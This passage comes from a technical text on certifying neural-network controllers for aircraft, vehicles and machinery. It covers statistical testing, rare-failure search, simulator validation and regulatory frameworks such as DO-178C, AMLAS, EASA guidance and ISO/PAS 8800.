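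Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Networks trained on the same data also share its gaps. For example, a vote between Ashton and colleagues' two airliner networks would not have helped at the angles of attack missing from their training data.

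A third reply is to test faster than real time. By Butler and Finelli's formula, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input per day needs only 1.3 years of testing, but a flight controller receives ten or more inputs per second. They saw little hope of speeding up tests of such a system. Today, a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. Computing time is no longer the obstacle, but these tests bound only the failure rate of the simulated plant.

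Engineers can also reduce what the tests have to show. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis is practical only if the design has few interacting components and their failures combine in simple ways. A run-time guard can provide such a design. If the network needs the guard once per 1,000 hours, and the guard fails on one demand in a million, the two together fail once per billion hours. Confirming the guard's failure rate takes three million failure-free demands, which is feasible on a test bench. But the test demands must resemble the states the network actually gets into, and those may be the hardest ones for the guard.

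### Comparing a simulator with the plant

To *validate* a simulator, engineers give it and the plant the same commands from the same starting state and compare the motions. They should use recordings that were not used to fit the simulator. Suppose they make 59 independent test stops with a car on dry roads, and the simulated stopping distance is never wrong by more than 1.2 metres. They can then be 95% confident that the error stays within 1.2 metres on at least 95% of such stops, though not on ice. A simulated dry-road stop with 3 metres to spare is therefore good evidence that the real car would have stopped in time, but a margin of half a metre is too small.

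Engineers also need to compare the simulated closed loop with the real one, because a controller can take the plant into states that are missing from the recordings, as ANYmal's walking policy did. Crashes are usually too rare to compare, but near misses are more frequent. If a simulated truck comes within a metre of another vehicle once in 10,000 km and the real truck does so five times in the same distance, the simulator misrepresents something important, even if its average errors are small.

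### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on ordinary conditions. To estimate a failure probability P to within about 10%, it needs roughly 100/P runs. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous conditions common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability density of a condition x, and q(x) the density in the simulations, each failure counts with the weight

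w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

and the estimate of P is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose a truck crashes whenever a normally distributed sensor error exceeds five standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers would need about 350 million randomly sampled runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%. If they instead draw errors centred on five standard deviations, about half the runs end in a crash. They then weight each crash by how likely its error was under the original distribution relative to the shifted one, and 570 runs give the same accuracy.

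The 570 runs depended on knowing where to look. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to fit a fast approximate model to the simulator and use it to guess where the failures lie. A wrong guess can be hard to notice. If the truck also crashes when the error is below minus five standard deviations, the 570 runs will almost certainly never sample that region. The estimate will then be half the true value, and nothing in the results will suggest a problem. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports this kind of bias in a test problem with three failure regions, where some samplers missed the third.

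Including some ordinary conditions in the test runs reduces this problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this to keep the weights bounded. If a tenth of the runs come from p, no weight can exceed 10, so engineers can calculate a valid confidence bound on P. They still won't find the second region with a few hundred runs, and the bound will be correspondingly wide.

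*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning for the search. An agent chooses a disturbance a at each step and receives the reward log p(a), which is higher for more likely disturbances. If the run ends without a collision, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. It therefore learns to cause collisions using disturbances that are as likely as possible.

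*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead while random errors distorted the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 metres, the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres. The planner uses rules and optimisation rather than a neural network, but the search treats it as a black box and would work the same way on a learned controller.

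In 2,000 random runs, the truck never collided. By the 3/n rule, its collision rate under this noise is probably below 0.15% per cut-in. Adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method trained a diffusion model, a network that generates random samples, to produce increasingly dangerous sensor errors, and 3.1% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. Both methods search for dangerous sensor errors, so these percentages don't estimate how often the truck would crash. On average, the sensor errors from adaptive stress testing were much less probable than those from the diffusion model.

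The collisions are more useful for diagnosis. The diffusion model caused nine, and Warner and colleagues judged that the truck's brakes could not have prevented four of them and that the planner was at fault in the other five. The agent that had learned to cause collisions in one cut-in also caused them in all 200 runs of two variants, with the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or shorter, so the weakness it had found was not specific to one scene.

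The search could change only the measured position of one vehicle, so it could not have found a crash caused by worn brakes. More generally, a fault missing from the simulator has zero probability there, so even a better search algorithm cannot find it. For example, no search could have found the bobbing of RAPTOR's quadrotors before the simulator included the measurement delay. Warner and colleagues did not compare their simulated collisions with the behaviour of a real truck.

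### What average error conceals

Tests on the real plant can reveal such faults if they cover enough of the operational design domain. If the domain has five conditions, such as wind and payload, each with four levels, there are 1,024 combinations. However, 16 well-chosen tests can include every pairing of levels from any two conditions, and 64 can include every combination of levels from any three. This is efficient if failures need only two or three conditions to coincide, but the X-15 accident involved more than three.

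Training data should cover the domain too, but their coverage is hard to measure. In *MLEAP Final Report*, the summary of the EASA project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues write that no method they tested measures completeness directly and that all of them needed expert interpretation. Completeness also conflicts with representativeness, because a data set that mirrors normal service contains few rare cases, and adding more makes it less representative.

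A network can have a low average error on test data and still make a few dangerous errors. Suppose its prediction of the air force on a drone is wrong by 0.1 N on average. The error might be 0.1 N in every state, which is harmless for a drone that weighs 14 N. Or it might be zero in 99% of states and 10 N in the rest, which could bring the drone down. The percentage of correct answers can hide dangerous errors in the same way. Most entries in the ACAS Xu table advise "clear of conflict". If 90% did, a network that always gave this advice would be 90% accurate and would never prevent a collision.

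The MLEAP team also tried *generalisation bounds*, theorems that give an upper limit on the gap between a network's average error on its training data and its average error on all inputs from the same source. For an ACAS Xu network with about 13,000 adjustable numbers and more than 13 million training examples, four such bounds, calculated after training, ranged from 0.008 to 0.1. For a network with 7 million adjustable numbers that looks for dents in aircraft, the same four bounds ranged from 15 to 4,642, which is too large to be useful.

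Even the tight bounds apply only to the average. The team ran a verifier on ACAS Xu networks and found inputs that violated three of the ten properties they checked. These properties describe single outputs, so a violation does not necessarily lead to a collision. But the network issues the advisory with the lowest predicted cost, and according to the EASA report, two costs may differ by only 1%. If the network overestimates the lower cost and underestimates the higher one by slightly more than half a per cent each, it issues the wrong advisory.

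### Conformal bounds and changing conditions

*Conformal prediction* sets a limit for the next error instead of the average one. The engineer runs the trained network on N new cases, sorts the errors by size, and takes the k-th smallest as the limit, where k is (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, its error will be within the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 999 cases and a δ of 1%, for example, the limit is the 990th smallest error. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls in the first 990 with a probability of 99%.

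This works for any network and any pattern of errors, but it does not make rare events easier to bound. For a δ of one in a billion, the engineer needs about a billion cases. The 1% is also an average over the whole domain, so all the large errors could occur in strong wind. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) warns that a variant of the method, which researchers had recently used in safety certification, does not give valid guarantees there, and recommends traditional binomial confidence intervals, the kind of calculation behind the 3/n rule.

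The proof no longer applies if conditions change after the engineer has collected the cases. Suppose the force errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 N, which puts the 99% limit at about 0.52 N. If rotor wear doubles the standard deviation, about 20% of errors exceed the limit instead of 1%. The engineer would have to collect new cases with worn rotors to restore the guarantee.

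Operators therefore need to watch for *drift*, a gradual change in conditions or in the network's errors after deployment. Run-time guards react within seconds, whereas drift may show only in records from many flights. If an operator checks one force prediction per flight and 1% should exceed the limit, about 10 exceedances in 1,000 flights are normal. An alarm set at 20 would sound falsely in about one in 300 such batches. If the true rate doubled, it would sound in about half of them. This method can detect that ordinary errors have become more common, but catastrophic failures are far too rare to show a trend. It also needs a measurement of the true force, which an accelerometer can supply on a drone, but many other predictions can't be checked against a measurement.

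### Retraining

Retraining the network on recent data, the obvious response to drift, produces a different controller. The MLEAP team repeatedly retrained a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, each time leaving out a single example from a very large data set. Accuracy on the training data changed by only about 1%, but accuracy on the test data changed by about 10% in either direction. Random variation in training may explain this better than the missing example does. Whatever the cause, a team that retrains a network on almost the same data cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

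In the 3/n formula, n returns to zero for the new network. The team may give the old hours some credit as prior evidence but has to justify how much, and the case for credit is weakest when they retrained because of a failure. The hazard analysis and the validated simulator remain useful, and every failure found so far becomes a test for the new version. In the development process that Galibert and colleagues propose, the team also repeats the evaluations when the requirements of the surrounding system change, even if the network stays the same.

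Neural-Fly and RAPTOR adapt in flight without changing their network weights, so each test flight is evidence about the same adaptive controller. If a network changes its weights in flight, like the one in NASA's F-15, testers also have to examine the learning rule, including how that rule changes the weights after hours of uneventful flight or a burst of bad sensor data.

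## Standards and official approval

Before a controller may perform a *safety function*, a task whose failure could hurt people, its developer must submit test results to the regulator. The developer must also explain how they decided what the controller has to do, and why the delivered program should behave like the tested one. For ordinary software, developers explain both by linking each part of the program to a stated requirement, but they can't link the internal parts of a neural network to requirements in this way.

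### DO-178C and traceability

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it. The developer first assigns each function a *design assurance level* (DAL), from A, where failure would be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. The developer then writes requirements, refines them into more detailed ones and writes code to meet those. All the code must trace back to requirements, and tests must cover every requirement. At levels A to C, the tests must also exercise all the code.

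A classical control law suits this scheme. The pendulum's damping gain of 6.35 follows from the weights in the LQR cost, which an engineer can choose to meet a requirement on settling time. RAPTOR's 2,084 network weights came from training on simulated quadrotors, and an engineer cannot trace the value of any one of them to a requirement.

The rule about exercising all the code also loses its purpose. In ordinary code, measuring coverage shows developers which parts they have not yet tested, although full coverage doesn't prove the code correct. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can exercise an entire network. If someone enters the second bias of the two-unit network for the weak pendulum motor as −9.4 instead of −4.9, a test with a prescribed torque of 3 N·m still gives the correct output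 of 3 N·m. That test runs every line of code and both branches of the ReLU, because one unit is positive and the other zero. Yet when the law prescribes 62 N·m, the network outputs 9.4 N·m, nearly twice the motor's limit.

### Safety cases and AMLAS

A developer who can't trace a network's weights to requirements can still argue for its safety with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Its main claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results.

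Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the argument for a learned component into six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can check on the network.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the network and record the design choices.
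5. Verify the network against its requirements.
6. Install it and test the complete system.

A failure at any stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for networks that learn before release from examples with correct answers. A controller trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have such examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the data sets of the third stage with plans for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they work.

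Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. A network reads 48 range sensors and sets the speeds of two wheels. It must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in zones that could damage the cargo. The main claim is that the network meets three safety requirements wherever these objects are. This claim assumes that the requirements are the right ones and that the simulator represents the vehicle. The evidence consists of three sets of tests:

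| Safety requirement | Developers' 1,000 random tests | Verifiers' 500 random tests | Verifiers' 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions before the energy runs out | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

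The vehicle did not meet the first two requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, although the random tests appear to support the claim. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the third stage. Ruling out these starting positions would not be enough, because the vehicle can come just as close to the obstacle later in a mission.

The verifiers also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 more runs and used it to calculate the same three figures. All three were within the limits, presumably because the model, like the random tests, averaged the difficult situations with easy ones.

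Even the random tests are weaker evidence than they look. A vehicle that reached the goal in only 58% of all missions would score 60.2% or better in about one of every twelve sets of 1,000 tests. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, so an average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20. Near the obstacle, the average was 23.5, so some missions must have exceeded the limit. A convincing safety case would need a confidence bound for each percentage and the longest time that any mission spent in the zones.

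### What EASA expects from an applicant

EASA has published the most detailed guidance on learned components in aircraft. Its concept paper of March 2024, Issue 02, isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. The table applies its main expectations, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, to the network that predicts air forces for the landing drone:

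| Evidence | Example for the landing drone |
|---|---|
| Intended function and operating conditions | Predict the extra force near a floor, at heights of 5 cm to 1.5 m |
| Safety assessment | The effect of a wrong prediction just above the floor |
| Data quality and coverage | Which heights, speeds and surfaces the recordings include |
| Training record | Enough detail to trace the network back to its data and settings |
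| Performance on independent data | Prediction errors on flights that the team did not use for training, with a limit on how much worse they could be in service |
| Robustness | How far sensor noise can change the predicted force |
| Transfer to the aircraft | A comparison of the network's outputs on the training computer and the flight computer |
| Recording in service | Data for monitoring the drone and investigating accidents |

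The limit on performance in service may be the hardest to supply, because the MLEAP project's bounds were tight for a small ACAS Xu network but useless for a large one. Werner (2026) writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that how to meet EASA's objectives is still an open question, because EASA doesn't specify tools or processes.

EASA also expects applicants to give pilots and engineers understandable information about how the system reaches its results. A pilot can't follow a hundred commands per second, but can use a warning that the controller has lost an actuator or reached its limits. On the X-15, no instrument showed the pilot that the adaptive controller had left the steering rockets off.

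According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only systems whose learned parts are below DAL B and are trained by supervised learning before release. The control laws that keep a fly-by-wire airliner stable are normally DAL A, so a network can't replace them under this guidance. A network that only adds a small, strictly capped correction might qualify if the safety assessment showed that even its worst error would have limited effects. EASA doesn't lower the assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

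### Proposed rules and reinforcement learning

EASA published its first proposal for formal rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. The proposal applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). EASA plans a second proposal to fit these general requirements into the regulations for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA was moving towards this step.

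EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning and *advanced automation* (Level 3), in which people may supervise an operation remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). The consultation ended on 12 August. The issue is still a proposal and, like the earlier ones, is guidance rather than law.

An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises its opening chapters. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and instead asks developers to define the conditions the system can handle and manage the remaining uncertainty. Developers must justify the data, scenarios or knowledge behind the system and show that it can handle new situations.

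For a policy trained by trial and error, the simulated scenarios are the closest equivalent to a data set. The developer would therefore presumably have to justify the ranges of masses and winds that the simulator draws from, and show that the simulator includes the effects that matter, such as the measurement delays that RAPTOR's simulator at first left out.

Applicants also need an agreed way to satisfy such rules. SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, the working group's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for the first issue. The group was then dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The standard was still a draft in October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives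 31 December 2026 as the new target.

The first issue will cover only models trained by supervised learning before release, up to DAL C. The group plans to add reinforcement learning in the second issue and is drafting a report on what the standard lacks for it, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Any requirements will come after that report, so developers of learned policies are unlikely to have an agreed aviation standard before the second half of 2027.

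The line between training methods may be hard to draw. RAPTOR's student had supervised final training, in which it copied correct commands from teachers, but the teachers had learned those commands by trial and error. A regulator would therefore probably ask for evidence about the teachers' training too.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA started with individual applications instead of general guidance for AI. Under its *issue paper* process, an applicant and the FAA agree on what evidence a new design needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a trial of this process with Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, a small network that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot in place of a slower calculation. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, data, training process and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such a network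 can comply with existing rules.

This precedent is narrow. Collins chose a DAL D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion. The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into existing certification, but it is not evidence that the FAA would accept one that moves an aircraft's control surfaces.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap supports starting with low-criticality functions and gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. If the FAA and EASA don't agree on common requirements, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice. The joint standard could prevent this, as DO-178C does for ordinary software, but only if both authorities adopt it.

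### Factories, road vehicles and machinery

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 3 function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once per 10 million hours. Confirming this rate by testing would take 30 million failure-free hours, so software developers instead follow techniques that the standard recommends for each level. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

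ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, sorts AI technologies into three classes by how well engineers can assure their safety. Existing safety standards suffice for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known methods are sufficient for the third. The report contains no binding requirements, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to include both requirements and guidance.

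ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a network that brakes too late on a wet road because its training data came from dry roads falls under ISO 21448. Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 build a safety argument for the AI system, much as they do with AMLAS.

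From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer can't avoid this assessment by following a recognised standard. The quoted wording clearly covers a guard whose network changes its own weights on the factory floor. It is less clear whether it covers a network whose weights are fixed before sale, since that network evolved only during training.

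### Frozen networks and continued learning

The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after release, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in service. Its first approvals will cover only fixed networks. The controllers described earlier have different prospects in aviation:

| Controller | What changes in service | Route to approval in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Landing drone's force model | Nothing in the network | EASA's current guidance below DAL B, or an FAA issue paper |
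| Drone-racing policy | Nothing in the network | FAA issue paper; EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning is still a proposal |
| Neural-Fly | 12 coefficients outside the network | Unclear, although the network itself is frozen |
| NASA's adaptive F-15 | The network's weights | Research flights, but no established route for routine service |

Neural-Fly's developers could argue that the network is fixed and that the adaptive law, which changes the coefficients, is ordinary code covered by DO-178C. But tracing that code to requirements doesn't show that the coefficients will stay within safe limits. The safety case would also need the stability proof, a limit on the coefficients and tests with bad sensor data. The first issue of ED-324 excludes adaptive machine learning, so the developers and the regulator would have to agree whether that exclusion covers a fixed network with changing coefficients.

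A developer can still learn from service data without changing the controller in flight. The aircraft records data, the developer retrains the network on the ground, and the regulator assesses the new version before release. This is much slower than adaptation in flight, but every aircraft flies a tested network. EASA also expects an analysis when the flight computer changes, even if the weights stay the same, because approval on the old hardware doesn't automatically carry over.

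### Do the rules block safer controllers?

Developers can object that such restrictions keep safer controllers out of use. Suppose a fleet flies 10 million hours a year and its classical controller causes one accident a year. If a learned controller would cause only one accident per 100 million hours, keeping the classical controller would result in about nine extra accidents every ten years.

The regulator, however, can't know the new controller's accident rate in advance. A million failure-free test hours would be consistent with that improvement, but also with one accident per 330,000 hours, 30 times the classical controller's rate, so approving the network on this evidence could either reduce or increase deaths.

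EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, replies that the required evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. According to the blog post on Proposed Issue 03, EASA could also lower the required assurance level by one step if AI demonstrably makes an operation safer overall. It would never do so for the most catastrophic failures, which would exclude a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

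Proposed Issue 03 also allows *shadow operations*, in which a system runs in real conditions to gather data. If a learned controller calculates commands while the classical one flies, engineers can compare the two without added risk. But the aircraft then reaches only the states the classical controller takes it to, so, as with imitation learning, small differences between the commands don't show what would happen if the learned controller were flying.

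### Does evidence about the process show safe behaviour?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, by contrast, considers the draft joint standard too focused on how developers build a network and not enough on how the finished network behaves. The distinction matters because a team can keep excellent records of its development process and still produce a dangerous controller.

Imrie and colleagues' example shows that paperwork alone can prove little. The published reward formula subtracts a collision penalty of −10, so the vehicle would gain 10 points by hitting the obstacle. The formal requirements also swap the codes for reaching the goal and colliding. The test results suggest that the team's programs did not contain these errors. A reviewer who only confirmed that the documents existed would have missed these errors, while reading the documents alone would have led to the wrong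 conclusion that the vehicle was trained to crash.

The FAA wants evidence about the finished network's accuracy, expected error and confidence, its sensitivity to small input changes, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, and how completely the data cover those conditions. SAE International and EUROCAE reply that their draft also sets performance requirements, and that controls on development limit errors and unintended behaviour. Evidence about the finished network and evidence about its development support each other. Tests alone can't establish a failure rate of one per billion hours, but an independent team with its own test plan can find weaknesses that the developers missed, as one did with the delivery vehicle near its obstacle.

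The FAA's list describes the network but not the closed loop, and the braking example showed that a network with correct outputs can still be part of an unsafe loop. For a controller, an applicant would also have to show how the network behaves with the plant, including its delays, its actuator limits and the forces that the model omits.
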